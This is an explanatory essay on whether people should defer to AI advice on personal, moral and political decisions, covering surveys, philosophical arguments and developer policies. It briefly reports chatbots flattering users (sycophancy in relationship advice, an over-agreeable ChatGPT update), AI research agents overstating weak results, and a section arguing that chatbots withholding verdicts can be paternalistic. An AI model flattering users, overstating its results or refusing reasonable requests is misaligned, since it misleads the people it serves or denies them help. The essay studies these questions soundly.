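Nearly four in ten people in CIP's survey thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but hardly any wanted it to decide for them. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, which suggests that they object to losing their say, whether to an AI or a person. Even if AI decided more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. If those views hold, better AI alone will not make people willing to be governed by it. CIP recruited its participants online and two-thirds were under 35, so its figures don't represent any country.

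The Rasmussen result is the exception. The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, sponsored the poll, and its question combined giving power to AI with taking it from most lawmakers. Some respondents may have liked the second idea more than the first. Even so, 49% of young voters opposed the proposal, more than supported it. In Britain, 80% opposed letting AI or robots make political decisions instead of MPs, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*.

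People who support giving AI political power in a survey may also not vote for it in an election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites one survey in which 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and another in which over 60% would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. But in Tama, a Japanese city of 150,000 people, a candidate who ran as an "AI mayor" lost support in later elections and received only 516 votes in 2022.

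There is little sign that support for AI in government has risen with private use, as it should have if private use made people readier to accept public control. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives rose slightly in each of three rounds in 2025. But Agnew, CIP's research director, put the figure at 37%, almost the same as in the ninth round. In the Rutgers surveys, AI use rose by 22 points in under two years, while the share of Americans confident that AI will act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults, who use chatbots most.

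A better test would repeat the 28-day trial and ask participants, before and after, whether an AI should decide parole or set their council's budget. If people who discussed their personal problems with a chatbot became more willing to accept this than people who discussed impersonal topics, private advice would be affecting their views on public decisions.

### Handing over routine decisions

Public opposition to rule by AI may offer less protection than these surveys suggest, because nobody may ever ask the public about it. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administration but less open to it making decisions that are complex or need discretion.

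Suppose a benefits office uses AI to sort applications. A year later, the AI also recommends which to refuse, and an official reviews each recommendation. The officials come to agree with nearly all of them, so the office gives each official more cases. Eventually they have a minute per case, and the AI in effect decides who gets benefits, though an official still signs every letter. Each change looks like a small improvement to something routine. A voter who firmly believes humans should make such decisions would never have had a chance to say so.

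Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn about this kind of rubber-stamping. They say the question is whether the person has the time, information and incentive to contest what the AI produces. A norm of deference would weaken the incentive further, because an official would have to explain herself only if she challenged the AI.

CIP's survey hints at how citizens might do the same. Few people wanted AI to decide for them, but 30.6% would let it generate their arguments, 26.6% would let it represent those arguments, and 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. Someone could let AI do all three and still feel that she was taking part.

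### Many people, few advisers

Even if people still made every decision, AI could gain influence by giving millions of them similar advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this a possible "monoculture of advice". They borrow the idea from research that found society can be worse off when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even if it makes each person's decisions more accurate.

Suppose 1,001 voters in a referendum each have a 70% chance of picking the better option, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is almost certain to be right, because the mistakes largely cancel out. Now suppose they all follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is more accurate, but the majority is wrong one time in five, because they all make the same mistakes. Real voters are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to one another, so the loss of accuracy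 would be smaller.

The same concentration gives influence to the companies that make chatbots. If 50 million people ask a chatbot about the same kind of decision, and a change in its training leads one in a hundred to decide differently, the company has changed half a million decisions. By comparison, a careers adviser with strong opinions might influence a few hundred people in her working life, and her clients could ask someone else. A company could have this influence without intending to, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that users who take the answers as neutral information may adopt the model's values without realising.

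The effect could also be self-reinforcing, because developers train new models on records of what people write and do. If earlier models have already influenced that behaviour, the new ones will learn from it and may strengthen it. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not solve this, because AI would also have influenced the people who wrote the rest.

In experiments cited by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, AI improved individual stories and ideas but made them more alike. Whether AI would also make decisions about jobs or marriages more alike depends on how many companies provide the advice, how similar their models are, how much the models adapt to each user, and whether people act on the advice. Personalised advice could keep decisions varied, but it would do less to limit a company's influence, since the company would still design the system that personalises it.

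### Resistance and rival advice

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and they may do so because of what they expect AI to become, long before it gets there. On this view, it is implausible that a society would slide into disempowerment without serious conflict. The growing anger in the Rutgers surveys supports this.

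Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Resistance is more likely to succeed while governments still need workers, taxpayers and voters.

People can also keep overruling AI for a long time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But most of them are simple statistical formulas and not very accurate. Six pretrial tools in one review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges may find it harder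 to overrule a more accurate system that drafts persuasive judgments for them.

Rival AI systems may disagree, which would force people to use their own judgment. For example, someone who gets opposite advice about a job from two chatbots has to decide which to believe. But this helps only people who ask more than one chatbot, and in early 2026 seven times as many Americans used ChatGPT as used Claude.

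### How doctors stopped hiding cancer diagnoses

People can reverse a norm of deference, as they did in American medicine. In the mid-twentieth century, American patients deferred to doctors so much that doctors often decided whether to tell them their diagnosis. In 1961, the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97% of the doctors who answered the same questionnaire at a hospital in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell patients they had cancer.

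Between the two surveys, cancer treatment had improved, patients had begun to demand more say, and American courts had required doctors to get informed consent, which means explaining a treatment and its risks before the patient agrees to it. Each survey covered one hospital and asked about doctors' preferences, so they don't show that patients became less likely to follow medical advice. Many patients still do what their doctor recommends, but they expect to be told the diagnosis and asked for their consent.

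A norm of deferring to AI might be harder to reverse than the norm among doctors of withholding the truth from patients. Doctors already knew how to tell patients the truth, and a hospital that told them did not lose business to one that kept quiet. A benefits office that wanted its officials to make decisions again would need enough people who still knew how to assess claims. A company that returned decisions to its staff might have to accept slower decisions than its competitors made. Reversing the norm would be easier if people had kept practising the decisions they wanted to take back.

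## Is it wrong to defer to AI when its advice is good?

Deferring to AI is reasonable when a person has good grounds to think that it answers the kind of question she is asking correctly more often than she does. She can have such grounds when it reads a medical scan, but she rarely has them when it advises her about her marriage, even if the advice turns out well. Philosophers disagree about whether people should answer moral questions for themselves no matter how reliable the adviser is.

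### The case for deference

People constantly defer to experts and would be foolish not to. A patient takes the drug her doctor prescribes, and a driver crosses a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations. Philosophers call such experts epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed to know about a subject than the person deferring to them.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question instead of adding to them, which is called pre-emption. A person should defer in this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. Zagzebski sees no conflict with autonomy, because the person uses her own judgment to decide whom to trust.

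Arithmetic supports replacing one's own reasons with an AI's judgment when the AI is more reliable. Suppose a woman would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 34 questions, and the AI would be right on 27 of those. If she always followed the AI, she would get 90 right. If she sided with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would get 80. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) calls this the track-record argument and considers how far it applies to AI.

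The argument doesn't require the authority to be human. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this sense. AI has now proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, so it is far better placed than any human expert to answer some questions.

Many people also have no expert to ask. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot's advice and her own guess. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise bans on AI legal advice as protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, object in general to defending AI on the grounds that it widens access, because a real need doesn't show that AI meets it. They are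 right, but since the tenant can't afford a lawyer, the advice only has to be better than her own guess.

### What the case depends on

Advice can be good without giving anyone a reason to follow it. If a nurse took a distant job on the advice of a horoscope and was happy there, the advice was good, but she was unwise to rely on it. To defer reasonably, she needs evidence that her adviser is reliable.

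That evidence usually comes from a track record, which she must be able to recognise as a good one. The adviser's answers must also not depend on what she wants to hear. Finally, it helps if someone is accountable for bad advice. AI meets these conditions much better in some fields than in others:

| | A mathematical proof | A medical scan | Whether to take a distant job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Experts can count how many proofs are correct | Trials can compare results with confirmed diagnoses | Nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out |
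| Recognising reliability | A program can check every step | Hospitals can look up error rates | The user has little to go on except how sensible the answer sounds |
| Independence from the user's wishes | A false proof fails however much the user wants it to succeed | The software doesn't know what the patient hopes | The chatbot hears one side and may agree with it |
| Accountability | Mathematicians who publish it stake their reputations | The doctor and hospital can face a lawsuit | The user mostly bears the consequences alone |

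Mathematics is the most impressive case for AI but a poor example of deference. A mathematician who has a program check every step of an AI's proof doesn't have to take the AI's word for it, and would accept the same proof from a stranger. AI's success in mathematics therefore shows how capable it is, but not that people should trust it where they can't check its answers.

Medical scans are a better example, because a doctor often can't see why the software flagged one. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, but that specialised imaging systems can come close to deserving deference if they have passed rigorous clinical tests, keep to a well-defined task and let doctors question odd results.

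On personal questions, an adviser's tendency to please can make its advice nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a chatbot approves of 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If a user thought her plan had a 50% chance of being good, the chatbot's approval should raise her estimate to only 53%. Anthropic found Claude sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationship guidance in spring 2026, though newer models do better.

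People can test whether an adviser is consistent even when they don't know the right answer. In Krügel and colleagues' study, run in December 2022, ChatGPT argued for or against the same sacrifice depending on the wording of the question, so at least some of its advice must have been wrong. Current models may be more consistent, but consistent advice can still be wrong.

Accountability doesn't make an answer true, and people rely on thermometers without holding them accountable. Accountability matters more when people can't check an adviser's record, because the threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence gives a doctor a reason to be careful. A chatbot has no licence, but its maker may take care in order to protect its own reputation.

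### When to overrule an authority

Some philosophers reject pre-emption because even a reliable authority can miss something. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger calls it a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. Lange thinks the usual objections apply even more strongly to AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record already takes into account everything they know. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice, because it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a person might. And if it gives no reasons, a user who discards her own is left with none.

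Lange suggests treating AI's output as a weighty reason alongside one's own. In practice, he would have people defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four things is true:

- The question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- An equally reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the AI probably didn't consider.

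This is closer to Zagzebski's view than it sounds, because a person still defers when none of the exceptions applies. But the exceptions can make people more accurate than always deferring would. If the woman with 100 questions overruled the AI six times and was right in four of those cases, she would get 92 right instead of 90. She has to choose those cases selectively, though. The freelance workers in Almog's experiment did not, so overruling the AI more often made them less accurate.

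At least two of the exceptions probably apply to the nurse. Nobody has shown that chatbots give reliable advice about whether to move for a job, and she knows things about her marriage that she didn't tell the chatbot. On Lange's view, she should consider its answer but not treat it as a verdict.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. This is a reason to doubt that AI is so capable in general that people should trust it on personal questions too.

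Their main evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

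The agents did all the engineering without human help but showed poor judgment about what would answer the question. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also stopped with more than half of their credit unspent. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

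The study shows that a system can be excellent at tasks with clear answers and still be poor at judging whether it has answered an open-ended question. It doesn't show that chatbots give bad personal advice, because a six-day research project is very different from a conversation about a job offer. Two papers are also a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. AI companies have since released stronger models.

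People also struggle to judge open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If specialists disagree this much about research in their own field, the nurse will find it hard to tell whether a chatbot's advice about her marriage is good.

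### Taking someone's word on right and wrong

Suppose the nurse asks whether it is selfish to make her husband move, the chatbot says no, and she believes this only because the chatbot said it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim given without reasons. Many philosophers find something odd about trusting such claims, though they would find nothing odd about trusting the chatbot on rents near the new hospital.

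Reliable moral advisers are hard to identify, but Hills points out that people are also unsure of their own moral judgments. The difficulty of finding a reliable adviser therefore can't explain why people feel they should think moral questions through themselves.

She thinks this is because testimony doesn't usually give people moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. Someone with moral understanding can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. If the nurse understood why moving wasn't selfish, she could explain it to her husband and judge whether it would be selfish if he had just won a promotion. Hearing the answer "no" doesn't give her these abilities, which, like swimming, can't be learned from a description alone.

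Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if a person does the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was the right thing to do acts rightly, but his action lacks moral worth. However, she accepts that some people should defer. She describes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why.

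Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that trusting moral testimony is no more problematic than trusting any other kind. As Hills explains, Sliwa thinks the examples that seem odd involve some other problem. The person may not know something obvious, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. The question may be so controversial that nobody is a reliable source. Or the person may be trying to avoid responsibility.

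Hüholt and Szech (2026) found that people delegate moral decisions to AI partly to shift responsibility, and that they adjust their beliefs about the AI's capability in ways that justify delegating. A person's confidence in an AI's moral judgment may therefore be partly an excuse for avoiding responsibility.

Fileva (2022) raises another objection to Hills in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*. People often rely on gut feelings about right and wrong that they can't explain, and few philosophers object, so a lack of understanding can't be the whole problem with deference. Fileva still thinks that moral deference needs a special justification. It's fine for a diner to save effort by letting a friend work out the tip, but it would be strange to save effort by letting the friend decide whether a war is just. She allows that moral deference can be justified, for instance when the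 stakes are high and the other person is more likely to be right.

The dispute matters less to the nurse than it may seem. Even if Sliwa is right, the nurse needs a reliable source, and a chatbot's good record in mathematics or medicine doesn't show that it is reliable about selfishness. If Hills is right, the nurse can still learn from a chatbot that explains its answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can lead to moral understanding when it involves cooperation, not just deference. Both sides could therefore approve of her asking the chatbot why and testing its reasons. But offering reasons may not be enough, since several experiments found that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons.

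### An adviser that uses your own values

A person could avoid deferring to AI on moral questions by giving it their own values and letting it work out what those values imply. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed such a system in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time, information or self-control. For example, someone who cares about animals may buy eggs from badly treated hens because the packaging misled her.

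Their adviser would ask what a user considers right in various situations, work out rules from the answers, and rank her options by how well they fit those rules. Its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". People who wanted to follow a tradition but didn't know what it required could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had helped to program. A panel of experts would set basic moral limits for all versions, so that none would advise killing or stealing.

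This turns much of the moral question into a factual one, where AI has an advantage. If the nurse wants to know which job would leave her more evenings with her children, she can let AI compare the rotas and travel times without giving up any moral judgment.

The proposal works less well when a person's values conflict. The nurse cares about both her career and her husband's happiness, and she is struggling to decide how much each should count. If the adviser infers the weights from her earlier answers, it may settle that question before she has.

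Giubilini and Savulescu expect that an artificial moral advisor would sometimes give advice that the user found unacceptable. For example, a user who wanted to do as much good as possible might learn that she should give half her income to charity. She could then give more than before, give a third instead, or decide her principle was too demanding. They see this as a benefit because it would make her compare her principles with her judgments and revise one or the other until they fit.

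Using an AI adviser that works from the user's own values would be consultation, because the user remains free to reject its advice. But Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the adviser might ideally persuade people towards more objective moral codes. It would then no longer work only from the user's own values. Critics quoted in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* think such systems should help people reflect and not act as moral authorities.

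Researchers have begun trying to build artificial moral advisers from language models, as in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*. In the original proposal, Giubilini and Savulescu wanted an adviser that stayed consistent and didn't favour anyone's interests unless the user told it to. An ordinary chatbot may fall short of this if it is sycophantic and sides with the user without being asked.

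### From delegation to abdication

Whether a use of AI is acceptable may depend more on what the user hands over than on the subject. In *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgment the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps. Epistemic control includes control over the knowledge behind the decision.

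A teacher who has read and marked an essay might ask a chatbot to make her comments clearer. She delegates little judgment, and she knows the essay well enough to notice if the chatbot changes her meaning. A teacher who pastes in thirty unread essays and asks for grades delegates nearly all the judgment and can't tell whether the grades are fair. Both use the same chat window, so Mühlhoff analyses the prompts, which he calls "delegation artifacts" because they show how people divide the work between themselves and the system.

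His case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration. In both, he argues, the software's design and the way an institution presents it can hide how much judgment people delegate. He thinks language models should remain tools, and that users must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify and take responsibility for their decisions. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication.

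These conditions are demanding. A patient who takes a drug on her doctor's advice usually can't judge the evidence independently, and nobody accuses her of abdicating. Mühlhoff's standard is more convincing for his own examples, because teachers and officials make decisions about other people. A student who fails is entitled to an explanation, and saying that an AI chose the grade doesn't provide one. The nurse mainly has to answer to herself and her family, though she may owe her husband a better reason for moving than a chatbot's recommendation.

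### When everyone defers

Deference can be reasonable for each person but bad for a society if everyone does it. Fileva argues that moral deference seems wrong because people in Western societies expect one another to help work out what is right, much as they expect one another to take part in politics. They leave physics to physicists because more opinions from the public wouldn't help. But she thinks a society is more likely to find the truth about moral questions if it consults everyone, since even a very wise person can't take every perspective into account.

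Fileva quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* to illustrate what people lose by deferring. The butler trusted his employer's judgment all his life, and he reflects, "I can't even say I made my own mistakes." His employer had been badly misguided but had at least chosen his own path.

Fileva acknowledges that not every society shares this ideal. Many religious and traditional communities encourage deference, and the philosopher John Kekes argues that people can flourish that way. She answers that people born into such a community may have to defer even when they can see that the authority is wrong, and that the authority may be a bad person. The same danger would arise with AI if one company's model gave nearly everyone the same flawed moral advice.

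A hypothetical example shows why individuals might not prevent bad advice from going unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same bad advice, and each person who thinks it through has a 1% chance of noticing the fault and warning the others. If all of them think it through, someone will almost certainly notice. If one person defers instead, that chance hardly changes, so she can reasonably save herself the effort. But if 990 people defer for the same reason, the chance that anyone notices falls to about 10%.

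Deference also makes it harder to tell whether deference is justified. People can know that an adviser is reliable only if some of them check its answers against something other than its own opinion. In medicine they can check against biopsies and later scans, but on moral questions they have little except one another's judgment, which is a weaker check if everyone has taken it from the same AI.

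A society could still tolerate a good deal of deference on moral questions, as long as enough people kept judging for themselves and the others were willing to listen to them. In the example, 300 people thinking independently would have a 95% chance of catching the mistake.

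## What could keep people consulting AI without deferring to it?

Developers can train or instruct chatbots to give fewer verdicts, and interfaces that make people think before accepting an AI's answer often reduce over-reliance. People tend to like both less than the ordinary versions. Most tests of these remedies measured only the chatbot's replies or used tasks with a right answer, so nobody has yet shown that any remedy leads people to make more of their personal decisions themselves.

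### Chatbots that leave the decision to the user

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), when a user asks a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. OpenAI called this "guiding—not deciding". The approach resembles the non-oracle roles that Cheng and colleagues describe.

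OpenAI then added the idea to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version instructs models to support users without "overreaching and making decisions for them" (OpenAI, 2025). If a user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether to leave him, the model should say that only she can decide and ask when her feelings started to change, rather than tell her that asking the question means it's over.

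Each rule in that version had a level of authority, which determined who could change it. (A developer here is a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models.)

| Question | What the model should do | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I break up with him?" | Help the user decide | Only OpenAI |
| "Should I buy Acme stock?" | Give information but no definitive advice | A developer |
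| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Present the context and different views without taking a side | A developer or the user |

So the document, as written, let a user tell ChatGPT to take a side on euthanasia but not to decide whether she should leave her boyfriend. OpenAI has since reorganised it around five values, including human agency, and adjusted some default behaviours, changes that Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates to 29 October 2026.

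Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models, though not all of its specialised ones. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, but accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection. By that standard, the nurse could let Claude do her pension calculation. Letting it choose her job would not meet the standard if she would be unhappy to realise that she had done so, as many of the people who donated their chat histories were.

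### Do the models comply?

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations. GPT-4o followed the Model Spec in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 points it covered, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for personal decisions. The requests were simple and everyday, so the results don't show how the models respond when a user keeps pressing for an answer. OpenAI ran the test on its own models and used GPT-5 Thinking, the highest scorer, as the grader.

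Cheng and colleagues tested whether models can give fewer verdicts. They collected prompts that had originally received a verdict and added a description of what the user wanted. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a quick answer. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals was not enough.

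In another version, the models had to guess what the user wanted. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the user wanted a quick answer in 49–58% of cases, compared with 0–8% for four small models that anyone can download. This suggests that commercial models tend to give quick answers unless told otherwise. It doesn't show that they break their makers' rules, because many of the prompts were probably writing requests, and a tenant who asks for an email to his landlord usually does want it quickly.

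Training had about the same effect as the added description. Cheng and colleagues trained the small models on pairs of replies, one with a verdict and one without, to prefer the one without. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, but an automated scoring system rated the quality of their replies lower.

A chatbot can also influence a decision just by asking questions. If it asks the woman with doubts about her boyfriend what changed, it directs her attention to what went wrong. Asking what she would miss about him might lead her toward staying. She would probably feel she had reached either conclusion herself, so a chatbot that only asks questions could be harder to resist than one that openly recommends leaving.

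### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before continuing. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses in which doctors reconsider a diagnosis. In an AI tool, it may mean hiding the AI's answer until the person has committed to her own. For example, a chatbot could ask the nurse how inclined she is to take the distant job, and why, before it comments on the offer.

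*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on people receiving advice from an AI. It reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

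Explanations are a weaker remedy because people have to check them. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Nobody can easily check whether the nurse should move, so a chatbot's explanation may only make its recommendation more persuasive.

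Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on writing tasks with 214 people. An AI produced a plan and a draft, such as a report based on product reviews. Before reading the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed no better than looking for assumptions alone, and possibly worse. Yet participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose its design by asking users would have picked the less effective one.

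Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If this is true in general, forcing may help least the people most inclined to defer.

Committing to an answer first also doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The freelance workers in Almog's experiment answered first and still switched, often sensibly, in more than half of their disagreements with the AI. But a first answer does give people a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them.

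Almost none of this research concerns personal decisions. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out, earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A trial with real decisions could ask half the participants which way they were leaning before the chatbot gave its view, and the other half afterward. If the people who answered first ended up further from the chatbot's recommendation on average, stating their leaning early would have reduced its influence.

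### What users can do by themselves

Without waiting for developers, users can decide before consulting AI, ask it for considerations instead of a verdict, or review their past conversations. TechRadar's *Don’t ask ChatGPT 'What should I do?'* is typical of current press advice, but there is little direct evidence that such advice changes how people decide.

Changing how people ask AI for help has the best support. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a short description of the user's goal changed the replies, and anyone can type one. The nurse could write that she wants to work this out herself and would like to know what people in her position tend to overlook. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had asked a chatbot for hints later did better without it than people who had asked for answers. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may already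 have differed.

People could also treat a chatbot's verdict like a coin toss and notice how they feel about the result. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted. If the chatbot recommends going and the nurse is disappointed, she has learned something about her wishes. But a chatbot, unlike a coin, can give reasons, and it may talk her out of her disappointment before she has thought about what it means.

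Reviewing old conversations can at least correct people's impressions of themselves. After seeing their results, 19 donors planned to ask for fewer verdicts. Of these, 16 wanted to change how they make decisions, for example by trusting their instincts more, and only three wanted to change how they talk to the AI. One donor said they asked AI to decide mainly when under stress, which is when people are least likely to remember a resolution. The researchers did not check whether anyone's behaviour changed, and seven of the donors said they wanted to expand their use of AI.

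### Protecting people who overrule AI

Resolving to question AI does little to help an official or doctor whose institution makes it risky to disagree with it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses part of this problem. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output. But an official who has to defend herself each time she overrules an AI may still defer to it.

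An institution could ask people for reasons both when they accept an AI's recommendation and when they reject it. Suppose a benefits office requires an official to write a paragraph to reject the recommendation but only click to accept it. A tired official with forty cases left will click. If she had to write two sentences either way, accepting would no longer be easier. The office would also have to promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned rejection that turned out badly, just as it wouldn't discipline someone for reasonably following an AI that was wrong.

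Hospitals could have radiologists record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's. This might make them think for themselves and also protect them in court, since mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. But it takes longer, and it leaves written proof when a radiologist sees the AI's warning and rejects it.

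### Practising without AI

People can't overrule AI sensibly if they have forgotten how to do the work. Airlines faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors.

When officials practice deciding claims without AI, the harm to applicants depends on whether anyone checks the decisions before they take effect. Suppose officials decide 10,000 claims a year, getting 90% right with AI and 85% right without it. If they handled one claim in twenty unaided, they would make 25 more mistakes a year. The office could avoid most of these mistakes by having officials decide those 500 claims alone and then compare their decisions with the AI's before sending any letters. It would pay for the extra time, but it would also learn how often its staff and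 the AI disagree and which tends to be right.

It is unclear how much practice without AI people need, because studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether doctors who use it lose any skill. One way to practice personal decisions might be to make the smaller ones without AI, such as how to reply to an irritated friend.

### How disclosure can backfire

Requiring people to declare their use of AI lets others judge how far to rely on the result. But people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, so anyone who expects to get away with hiding it has a reason to hide it. A strict rule could then punish honest people and lead everyone to underestimate how common AI use is.

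Simply declaring AI use also doesn't distinguish consulting AI from deferring to it. A solicitor who asked a chatbot to look for gaps in her argument would tick the same box as one who pasted in the chatbot's whole argument without reading it. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins thought better of a doctor who used AI to verify a decision than of one who let it lead, so people who only consulted AI would benefit from a form that asked how they had used it. Lying on the form would be harder if people had to keep a dated note of their first opinion.

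### Users may prefer a verdict

The main obstacle for developers is that a chatbot may be less popular if it leaves decisions to the user. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues preferred replies that gave verdicts, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. A user who asks whether to take a job and gets five questions in return can also ask a competitor's chatbot.

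OpenAI says its interests match its users'. Its August 2025 statement said the company cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than whether they do what they came for, and that people who find it helpful will return and subscribe. This is plausible for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet, where users can tell whether the help worked, but less plausible for the nurse. She or he can judge the chatbot only by how the conversation felt, and a confident answer may feel more helpful than a list of considerations.

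Companies respond to such preferences. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 the company cut how long one of its models reasons before replying, because "users prefer faster responses". But OpenAI has also gone against what pleases people in the moment. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and in October 2026 it made the version for free users less flattering.

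People may also choose differently in the moment than they would as a general policy. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 donors how AI should respond to subjective personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The donors had just seen how often they asked for verdicts, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, there may be a market for a chatbot that gives fewer verdicts, at least among people who know how often they ask for them.

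### Is it paternalistic to withhold a verdict?

An adult who asks a clear question may reasonably resent a chatbot that won't answer it. She may have thought about a job decision for weeks, know all the considerations, and want to hear what someone else would do. Friends answer such questions all the time. Zagzebski argues that people can use their own judgment in deciding whom to defer to, so a company that refuses on principle to let its chatbot answer is imposing its own idea of how people ought to live.

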